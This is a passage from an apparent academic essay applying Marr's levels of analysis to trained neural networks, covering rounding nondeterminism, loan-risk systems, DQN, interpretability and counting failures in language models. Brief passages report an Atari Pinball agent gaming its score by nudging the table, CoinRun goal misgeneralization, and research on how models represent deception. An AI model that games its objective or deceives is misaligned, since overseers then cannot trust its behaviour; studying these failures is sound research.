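The 6502's implementational level is easy to identify because it consists of transistors, but a neural network's is less obvious. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat a cash register's implementation as a physical device, but look for an AI system's implementation in its layers, units and attention heads. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) similarly places it in "weights and units".

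A model's weights are numbers, so the same file of weights can run on many different chips, and in principle a person could do the calculations with a pencil. If the implementational level has to be physical, as Marr's definition suggests, then the chip is the implementational level, and the weights belong to a mathematical description of what the chip is doing.

McClamrock's version of the levels, in which one program can run on top of another, allows both answers. We need to look at a network's weights and activations to learn how it carries digits, and at the chip to learn how it multiplies activations by weights. This suggests that people who study networks can usually ignore the chip, because any chip that does the arithmetic correctly will produce the same output, although in practice chips don't do the arithmetic exactly.

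### How rounding changes an answer

Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16. Between 1 and 2, this format can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the chip has to round everything in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
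- If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 makes 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

The chip's addition does not meet one of Marr's conditions for the cash register, which was that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).

The order of additions varies because language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which divide long sums among many small processors. The fastest way to divide a sum depends on the GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three GPU designs. The search returned the same settings for all three designs in only three of the nine calculation sizes they tried.

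These small differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software always took the most probable token, so the two answers differed at that word. The rest of the answers could then differ too, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

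Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave three models four sets of mathematics and science problems on each of the three GPU designs, with the same weights and prompts, and always took the most probable token. Depending on the model and the problem set, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic reduced this share to about 0.5% or less. When they also fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the arithmetic, the differences disappeared in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and only one problem still differed in the twelfth.

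They also found a source of false alarms. One model's standard prompt included the current date, so if a test ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and the resulting change in output could look like a difference between the GPUs.

Answers can vary even on the same hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". A GPU returns exactly the same result when it repeats the same calculation, but a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. When the researchers made that order independent of batch size, all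 1,000 responses were identical.

Rounding has a much smaller effect on a model's accuracy. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared a small model on two GPUs of the same general design. The text differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point, and all nine of the main findings it rechecked stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues found that one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 hardware and batch settings, but the test had only 30 problems, so each answer was worth more than 3 points. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem and averaged the scores, the standard deviation across six settings was below one point for every model.

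The software that runs a model can matter more. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six programs for running models, using the same weights and GPU. One model's score on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Rounding is only part of the reason, because the programs also have different default settings for processing the model's token scores before choosing a token. So there is at least one more layer between the weights and the chip that can affect the answers.

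Strictly speaking, a file of weights determines a function in extension only in combination with a number format, an order of operations and the software's settings. But these details explain much less than the weights do. The weights are the main reason that "know" and "have" were nearly tied and that thousands of other words were far less likely, while the order of additions explains only which of the two ranked higher.

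### What a perfect copy leaves out

Once these details are fixed, anyone with the weights can predict a network's output exactly by running a copy. They can also change any weight or activation, restore it, and try another change. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain. Biologists have mapped all the nerve cells and connections of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Krakauer and colleagues still describe our understanding of how the wiring produces behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete".

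But running a copy predicts the output only for the inputs that somebody runs. The 6502 adds numbers from 0 to 255, so checking its addition by simulation would take 65,536 runs, one for each pair. Someone who understood how the one-bit adders pass on carries could see that the sums would be right without running any of them. Nobody could run every possible prompt through a language model, so an explanation that covers untried inputs is much more valuable there.

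Unlimited intervention has a similar problem. Neuro4ML's *So what would work?*, part of an online neuroscience course, suggests that removing several parts at once may be more informative than removing one. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter may have had a backup. But the 6502's 3,510 transistors form about 6 million pairs, and a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs of weights. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the weight pairs, so they need some idea of what the network is computing, or how, to decide which ones to try. Jonas and Kording could check their results against the engineers' written design, but a trained network comes with no such design.

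## Marr's levels applied to machine learning

People who deal with a trained network need to know different things about it. A rejected loan applicant wants to know the reason for the decision, while an engineer wants to know which part of the system to change. Zednik argued in 2019 that Marr's levels can sort these questions, because different questions belong to different levels. Later writers applied the levels to different things, some to how a system learns and others to the ways of studying it.

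### Four questions about a loan

Zednik splits the computational level into questions about *what* a system does and *why* it does it. Questions about *how* it does it belong to the algorithmic level, and questions about *where*, meaning in which physical parts, belong to the implementational level. His main example is a system that a bank has trained on the records of past loan applicants, including their income, date of birth, home address and whether they repaid on time. The system takes a new applicant's details and returns a number for the risk of lending to them.

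A bank teller who enters a loan applicant's details into a risk-assessment system needs to know what the system does with them. If the system takes dates of birth with the year first and the teller enters the day first, it may return far too high a risk. If the teller enters everything correctly and the system returns 0.794, the loan officer who makes the decision needs to know that this number represents a fairly high risk that the applicant won't repay. Zednik counts what the number represents as part of the "why".

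Zednik treats what the system does as a function f, which takes one set of numbers to another. A regularity f′ in the environment relates people's incomes, ages and addresses to how reliably they repay. To explain why the system computes f, we have to show that f tracks f′. If the bank installed an exact copy in a country where income has little to do with repayment, the copy would return 0.794 for the same entries by the same steps, but 0.794 would no longer be a good reason to refuse a loan. We couldn't find this difference by examining the machine, which is why Zednik says that people with a why-question should be "looking out" at the environment.

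The environment can mean either the data the system learned from or the setting in which people use it, and Zednik allows for both. The two can differ. If the bank trained its system on loans from an economic boom and then used it in a recession, the boom would explain why training produced f, but only facts about the recession could show whether f was still appropriate. In Marr's cash register example, by contrast, the customs of shops explain both why engineers made the register add and why addition is still appropriate.

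Inspectors also ask why-questions, such as whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk. Zednik suggests they use a *heatmap*, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output. For the classifier that recognized horses by a watermark, a heatmap would highlight the watermark.

Facts about the world outside a system may not be enough to show an inspector which information the system relies on. Suppose that most immigrants in a city live in a few districts, and that people in those districts repay less often. Birthplace and address are then both correlated with repayment, so the inspector can't tell from these facts which one the system uses. If birthplace is one of the inputs, the inspector can change it alone and see whether the score changes. If it isn't, the system might still compute a likely birthplace from the address. To find out, the inspector would have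 to look inside the system for what Peacocke called the information the algorithm draws on.

How-questions mostly concern developers. Zednik imagines that the loan system has learned to sort people into categories roughly like "honest" or "foolhardy". In this example, it counts someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, although a bank employee would have seen nothing unusual about them. An engineer who wanted to prevent this would need to find the category and its effect on the score. Where-questions matter to more people than we might expect. Past applicants may want to know which country's servers hold their data, and crash investigators may need to recover data from a particular part of a self-driving car.

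### A system that learned to play Atari games

Zednik warned in a footnote against confusing the program a system runs with the learning algorithm that produced it. Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels mainly to the learning process in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020). They hoped this would help researchers who kept talking past one another. One of their examples is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images and the score.

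At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. Hamrick and Mohamed express this with the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Leaving chance aside,

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

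At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which adjusts estimates of Q to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Suppose DQN estimates that moving left is worth 4. It moves left, earns 1 point, and estimates that the best next move is worth 5. If γ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so training raises the estimate from 4 towards 5.5. The SARSA algorithm would instead use the estimate for the move the player actually makes next, which may not be the best one. Hamrick and Mohamed put the software at the implementational level, including the type of neural network and the store of past moves from which DQN keeps learning.

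They then take up a complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could be a complaint about the goal, since the objective rewards points and not the discovery of objects. Someone who wants a system that understands objects could add that to the objective. It could also be a complaint about the network, which spreads information about the screen over many units and so may represent separate objects badly. A researcher will not persuade a critic by answering one complaint when the critic meant the other.

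Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, reply that this kind of analysis can help people make design decisions but doesn't show what a trained network represents or what algorithm it has learned. (Adam Davies, not the philosopher Martin Davies.) Hamrick and Mohamed's description would fit both a trained copy of DQN that works out where the ball will land and one that relies on some feature of the screen that usually goes with a good move. Davies and Khakzar say that without interpretation, we can apply Marr's middle level to a trained network only trivially. We can call its activations the representations and its arithmetic the algorithm, but that is equally true of every network with the same architecture.

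They distinguish two ways to go further. *Semantic interpretation* is the study of which properties a network represents, such as the ball's position, and how these contribute to its behaviour. *Algorithmic interpretation* is the study of what the network does with those properties, such as combining the ball's position and direction to predict where it will land. They also say that Hamrick and Mohamed's examples consider algorithms but never representations. This isn't quite right, because in an example about predicting which hospital patients will get worse, Hamrick and Mohamed discuss whether to group measurements into six-hour blocks. But designers choose those blocks, so the objection still holds for representations that arise in training.

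| Marr's level | DQN's learning procedure | A trained DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Finding a way to play that earns high scores | Choosing a good move for each screen |
| Algorithmic | Q-learning | Perhaps predicting where the ball will land, but we can't tell without interpretation |
| Implementational | The software that carries out Q-learning | The weights and units, or the chip |

Hamrick and Mohamed filled in the middle column, and Davies and Khakzar want to fill in the right-hand column. Completing the middle column would not fill in the main entry in the right-hand column.

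### Where circuits and representations belong

He et al. (2024) use the levels to sort methods for studying trained networks, with deception as an example. At the computational level, researchers can ask what purpose deception serves in a model's behaviour and what determines whether the model will lie. At the algorithmic level, they can ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementational level, they can ask whether these representations are in particular units or spread throughout the network. He et al. thought that most research had been about implementation and that the computational level needed more attention.

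Ku and colleagues match each level to a field whose methods researchers can borrow: computational modelling for the top level, cognitive psychology for the middle, and neuroscience for the bottom. At the top level, researchers reason mainly from the training objective. At the middle level, they infer a model's representations from its answers. For example, researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of pairs of musical notes. The ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again for notes an octave apart, as people's ratings do. This pattern fits a helix in which each turn is an octave, so that a note lies directly above the same note an octave lower.

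These papers agree that circuits belong at the implementational level, but disagree about representations that researchers find by examining activations. Davies and Khakzar disagree with both about circuits:

| | Circuits | Representations found in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Khakzar | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| He and colleagues | Implementational | Algorithmic |
| Ku and colleagues | Implementational | Implementational |

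The disagreement is about whether a finding's level depends on how researchers obtained it or on what it describes. Ku and colleagues mostly classify findings by method. Questioning a model resembles psychology, and recording its activations resembles neuroscience. The helix is therefore an algorithmic finding when it comes from a model's ratings, but it would be implementational if researchers found it in the activations. They classify the circular activation patterns that networks use for cyclical data as implementational. In contrast, He and colleagues put the geometry of activations at the algorithmic level because it describes how a network represents information. They seem to treat circuits differently because a circuit consists of particular units and connections.

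Marr's definitions support Davies and Khakzar's view, since he put representations and steps at the middle level without specifying how to discover them. But "circuit" can mean either part of a network or what that part does. In OpenAI's model for closing quotation marks, "register the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end" describes an algorithm, while a list of the connections that do this describes its implementation. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. The choice of label does little harm unless it leads someone to assume that research on circuits can't tell us about a network's algorithm.

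### Learning as a level of its own

Pillow, a neuroscientist who used to teach Marr's levels, says he turned against them partly because of the rise of deep learning (Pillow, 2024). Engineers had built systems that recognize objects without first working out the kind of theory Marr wanted.

In 2012, Poggio had cited a similar development as a reason to add learning as a level above computation. Someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognize objects can build one that does, without knowing which algorithm it will end up with or which facts about the world it will use. He suggested that an account of how a system learns, including its built-in assumptions, might be "deeper and more useful" than an account of what it has learned. He admitted that this was often an oversimplification and thought that a full understanding required every level. Although he wrote in the same report that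 deep learning was probably "just a distraction", his argument applies well to today's neural networks.

Keith Nishihara objected that learning has three levels of its own, which leads to two columns like those in the table for DQN. Joel Leibo did not see how anyone could completely describe a system at the level of learning. His doubt seems right, because Marr's levels all describe the same process, while learning is usually an earlier one. Training changed the adding unit's weights, but they don't change when the finished unit adds 3 and 4. The two processes are harder to separate in brains, which keep learning while they work.

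An account of training could still be the best explanation we have of a trained network, whether or not it counts as a level. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) took this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students can understand those lines, but nobody can explain how the millions of trained weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

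Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short account of the weights exists. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. No such short set of rules is known for Go. People have written many books of advice about it, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be similar, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from a few principles, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Researchers had shrunk networks for classifying photographs, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of the smaller networks either.

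This is a good argument against a short summary of everything a network has learned, but a weaker one against a short account of how it uses what it has learned. Nobody could have reduced DECtalk's table of irregular words to a few rules, but its procedure for using the table was easy to describe. The harder case is a procedure that has no short description itself, as in Marr's Type 2 theories. Evaluating a position in Go may be an example. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether someone will find a suitable language for describing trained networks. They say such a language should let us write a powerful network directly, without training it.

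In the meantime, Lillicrap and Kording recommend concentrating on objectives, learning rules and architectures. Richards and colleagues proposed a similar framework for neuroscience in 2019. But *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) observes that the link from these three ingredients to the trained network is "typically not rigorous". The horse classifier shows one reason why. If the photographs had carried no watermark, the same objective, learning rule and architecture could have produced a network that recognized horses by their shape. The explanation would therefore have to include the data too, but Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody can grasp a large collection of images as a whole.

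Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope to make the link rigorous with a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. One success concerns the *learning rate*, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Normally the best learning rate falls as engineers put more units in each layer. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings to keep the best rate nearly the same, so engineers can find it with little compute on a small network and then use it for a large one.

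Simon and colleagues expect their theory, learning mechanics, to need help with questions about what a network's activations mean. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on the insides of trained networks to biology, and research on models' capabilities and goals to psychology. They say these three roughly correspond to Marr's levels. This puts the theory of training at the lowest level, whereas Poggio put learning above the computational level. Learning is hard to assign to a fixed level because a theory of training can cover anything from the movement of single weights to the reason a task is worth learning.

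### Safety and the trained network as a whole

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires an account of how a trained system works as a whole. They specify that they mean the structure that emerges in training, not the architecture its programmers specified. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems understand their capacities and limitations and can intervene when something goes wrong. Testing helps, but it can't cover every input.

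One example is CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP could classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A heatmap could show that the label affected the answer, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew about these units could predict that other labels might fool CLIP too. The same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

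CLIP's training also explains part of the mistake. Words in a picture often match the text beside it, so units that respond to both would be useful for CLIP's task. But we couldn't conclude from the training alone that CLIP had developed such units, or that a label could outweigh the apple. Studying the training can help explain how the weakness arose, but someone deciding whether to install the scanner needs to know about the network they have.

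The example supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook's, because the researchers explained the mistake by understanding only one feature of CLIP, not the whole model. The case for understanding the whole model is that nobody knows in advance which part will cause the next failure. Kästner and Crook accept that this would take a lot of resources, and that nobody could inspect the 175 billion weights of a model like GPT-3 one by one. They hope this won't be necessary, because the same patterns recur in many places and a fairly abstract account may be enough for some purposes.

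Their main evidence comes from Chris Olah and colleagues' work on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Over five layers, the network builds curve detectors out of detectors for simpler lines. This involves more than 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe the method in a few sentences. One of them then set the weights of similar detectors by hand, and these responded to images much as the trained ones did. That meets Lillicrap and Kording's standard for a useful description, at least for one part of a network. But curves are simple, and Lillicrap and Kording's doubts were mainly about networks that need information about things like balloons.

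## Explaining a trained network by its training task

Marr would have started with the task a network performs, not with its units. The task looks easier to identify for a trained network than it was for vision, because engineers must write down an objective before training begins. Ku and colleagues recommend starting with this objective and using it to predict how the system will behave, because it is one part of the system that people understand well. Simon and colleagues add that the data, the architecture and the rule for adjusting the weights are just as open to inspection. Since none of the training process is hidden, they think the obstacle to a theory is its complexity.

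But people can know an objective perfectly without knowing what will satisfy it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learned to play Atari Pinball better than people do. Without ever using the flippers, it moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. This strategy was very effective at scoring points, which was the network's objective. If a training objective explains a network at the computational level, it should help us predict behaviour we haven't yet seen.

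### Traces of next-token prediction

The best-known attempt to make such predictions is by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected training on next-token prediction, also called autoregression, to leave traces in a model even when people use it for something else, much as our ancestors' life on four legs has left us prone to back pain.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model that predicts text should find the output that is most probable given the input, and

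P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Many tasks have only one correct answer. For example, only one message fits a given text coded in *rot-13*, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The first factor should be zero for every other message, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained network is unlikely to estimate the first factor perfectly.

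Suppose the correct message is "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." A network might put the first factor at 0.9 for this message and at 0.02 for the same message with "changed" in place of "chanted". If the version with "changed" is 100 times as common as text, it scores higher, with 0.02 × 100 = 2 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the correct message. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made this mistake, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues report in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the journal version of the study. They place the analysis at Marr's computational level because they claim that a system that predicts text well should behave roughly as if it calculated the two factors, not that GPT-4 actually calculates them.

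They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, and when the task itself is common. They also expected common inputs to help, but less. They then tested models on eleven tasks, and GPT-4 showed large differences:

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy in the common case | Accuracy in the rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 97% when the answer is 30 | 17% when it is 29 |
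| Decoding rot-13 | 51% when the message is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely string of words |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the three most common shifts on the internet, but fewer than 3% at any other shift. When it was very uncertain of the answer, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a shift-10 sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be". The formula explains this, because when every message seems to fit the input about equally well, the most common text has the highest probability.

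These results are hard to get from a theory that mentions only how difficult counting is. For example, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) models counting without step-by-step reasoning as a noisy estimate, where the noise grows in proportion to the count N:

accuracy = 2Φ(1 / 2Nσ) − 1

Here σ is the noise for a count of one, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the formula gives 50% for a count of 30, it gives about 51% for 29. The formula may well describe how accuracy declines over long lists, but it cannot produce a drop from 97% to 17% between neighbouring numbers. McCoy and colleagues could predict that drop from how often people write "30".

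These experiments are good evidence that the training text matters, but weaker evidence that learning by next-token prediction in particular matters. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models text would probably favour common text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

GPT-4 answered most of these questions directly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, although it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. But it was still more accurate when the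 correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

By 2026, most models could easily tell 29 items from 30. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. A typical model was almost always exactly right up to some limit and almost always wrong beyond it. The median limit was 50 items, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. For 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change was zero.

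Past the limit, many wrong answers landed on the same round numbers whatever the true count was. We would expect this from McCoy and colleagues' analysis if a model had lost count and fallen back on common numbers. But other answers were wrong by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. A preference for common numbers can't explain an answer of 237 when the true count is 337. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words or as separate digits, the model was still often exactly 100 too low. So the mistake probably happens before the model writes its answer, perhaps during its reasoning, and nothing in the training task obviously predicts it.

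*Rashid* (2026) gave a model enciphered text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French without saying which language it was. The model consistently guessed English. This is consistent with the model falling back on the text most common in its training data, if English dominated that data.

### Comparing a model with an ideal

To predict text well, a model has to make good guesses about the events the text describes. Bayes' rule gives the best guesses from the evidence and a *prior*, which is what a system expects before it sees the evidence. Researchers can therefore work backwards from a model's answers to the prior it behaves as if it had.

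Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. They assumed that, for each string,

observed preference = prior preference + evidence + noise,

where a preference is the logarithm of how much more probable the model considers one shift than another. Random letters provide no evidence for any shift, so the evidence term is zero, and combining many strings reduces the noise. What remains is the prior. All three of the small models they tested favoured some shifts over others, and each had its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior summarises a model's behaviour and need not be stored anywhere inside it. In Peacocke's terms, they make no claim about the information that the model draws on.

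Other researchers compare models with the rules of probability, as Marr compared a cash register with the rules of arithmetic. Two of the rules are

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, so someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50% breaks a rule of probability. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 systematically broke such rules in much the same ways as people do. Language models also make the human error of judging an argument valid more often when its conclusion is believable. Ku and colleagues treat these departures from the ideal as clues to what needs explaining at the lower levels. They also warn that a failure may come from the wording of the question rather than a lack of ability.

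But these may not be departures from the ideal for a language model. People wrote most of its training text, and people's judgements of probability break these rules. A system that predicted human writing perfectly would break them too. GPT-4's answers are mistakes if its task is to judge probabilities, but may be correct if its task is to predict what people write. Marr did not have this problem with the cash register, because its builders and users wanted it to do the same thing.

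### One objective, several functions

So far, the training task has suggested some good predictions. The argument against relying on it is that training may find any of several solutions to the problem defined by the objective.

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the network got the coin in 59% of levels, mostly because it was on the way. A program that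 just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5%.

In the training levels, a player could earn the full reward by going to the coin, going to the end wall, or always moving right, so the objective does not distinguish between these rules. To find out which one the network had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Training had also produced a second part of the system, called a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. So one part had learned to move right and the other to value the wall, although both had learned from the same levels and rewards.

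A defender of the training task can reply that it includes the data as well as the objective, as McCoy and colleagues define it, and that changing the data in CoinRun did change the result. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the network much better at finding it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. This is a good reply to the claim that the training task explains nothing. But the original levels and the objective together still allowed all three rules, and nobody could have worked out from them which rule each part would learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever rule is easiest to learn, but which rule is easiest depends on the network and the learning procedure as well as the task.

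The horse classifier raises a similar problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the training set, not in all of them, as Budding's account has it. The classifier was also an older kind of statistical model, not a neural network. It did depend heavily on the watermark. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They also trained a neural network on the same pictures. It scored well too, but it relied on the horse and rider, and removing the mark made almost no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the network had already learned from other pictures. The network also had a shortcut of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that software had added to make the pictures square.

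Language models differ in this way too. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models identical lists of 3 to 15 items to count. All seven had learned to predict the next token, but they made different mistakes:

- Qwen 2.5 32B often turned an odd count into a nearby even one. In one comparison, it was right every time for lists of ten and only 5% of the time for lists of eleven.
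- When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low.
- OLMo 2 32B gave the same few middling numbers again and again.

All seven also counted random strings of letters and digits better than they counted common words. We would expect the opposite if unfamiliar input made the task harder, although random strings may be easier to tell apart than words.

With enough ingenuity, someone could explain each of these patterns by how often certain numbers appear in text, but they would need a different explanation for each model and would choose it after seeing the mistakes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models in general, we cannot tell in advance from knowing that they predict tokens what shape a pattern in their answers will take, or why models with different training show different patterns.

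### More than one training objective

A further difficulty is that next-token prediction is usually only the first stage of training. Companies then train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and they may also reward it for solving problems correctly. McCoy and colleagues set the later stages aside in their original study, reasoning that the first stage is much longer and so probably shapes the model more.

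*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) gives the usual objective for training with rewards. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the earlier model),

where β is a positive number and the distance measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Imagine that the earlier model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and that correct answers earn a reward of 1. The objective is highest when each answer's new probability is proportional to

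old probability × e^(reward/β).

With β at 0.5, the correct answer gets 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and the wrong one gets 0.8. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the correct answer a probability of about 65%. If the earlier model had started at 2%, the same calculation would give about 13%. The new objective therefore contains the results of the old one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes this as redistributing probability within what the model learned earlier (2026). Some researchers leave out the distance penalty, but training still starts from the earlier model.

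The stages can also be hard to distinguish. In a method called STaR, a model generates solutions to problems and then trains on the ones that reach the right answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, each round of STaR is mathematically the same as next-token prediction on a different mixture of text. Whether STaR gives the model a new task then depends on whether we count the data as part of the task.

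McCoy and colleagues concluded from their work on o1 that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a system has had. That seems right, but it makes the approach harder to test. They explained o1's improvement by its training in reasoning, and its remaining preference for common text by its training in next-token prediction. If the preference had disappeared, they could have explained that by the training in reasoning too. To predict the outcome, they would have needed to say beforehand how strong each influence would be.

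Testing a model after each stage of training can separate the stages' influences. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen models already did worse on odd counts before they learned to follow instructions, and that later training widened the gap. OLMo's wrong answers were mostly small numbers after the first stage and shifted towards mid-sized ones later. In both cases, more than one stage contributed to the finished model's mistakes.

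### Purpose without a designer

Marr could explain why a cash register adds by pointing to what shoppers expect of a bill, because an engineer built the register to meet those expectations. No engineer decided that the CoinRun network should move right or that GPT-4 should favour 30 over 29. Can training give a computation a purpose, as many people think natural selection does?

One answer is that it can. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and find them again months later. Their spatial memory is better than that of related scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Nobody designed the nutcrackers' memory, but it helped their ancestors survive, so it seems natural to say that it is for finding seeds. Training, like natural selection, keeps changes because of their effects. The weights in the simple adding network ended up close to 1 because moving them in that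 direction made its sums more accurate. Training calculates which direction to move in, whereas natural selection acts on variants that already exist, but this difference doesn't seem to matter to the argument. On this view, even GPT-4's preference for 30 has a purpose. The preference would be a fault in a system for counting, but GPT-4 predicts text, and 30 is a sensible guess when the count is uncertain.

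The other answer is that selection only shows what worked in the past. The cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving things helped its ancestors catch flies. We could say that the cells are for detecting flies, or for detecting small dark things that move. In a pond, such things were nearly always flies, so the frog's history fits both descriptions. We know more about the CoinRun network, because its engineers specified a reward for getting the coin, so we can say that moving right was *for* getting the coin. But that doesn't tell us that the network computes "move right" rather than "go to the coin", and it doesn't make moving right a good idea once the coin is somewhere else.

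Both sides can use the appetite for rich food as an example. McCoy and colleagues point out that people crave fatty food because it was scarce when the craving evolved. Langosco and colleagues mention rich food to show that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures that mostly pursue other things. These claims are compatible, because selection can explain where the craving came from even if the craving is not appropriate now that fatty food is plentiful.

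Likewise, training can explain why a system computes a function, at least for features that training favoured because they improved the score, but it doesn't show that the function suits new conditions. The loan system, for example, learned in a boom and was then used in a recession.

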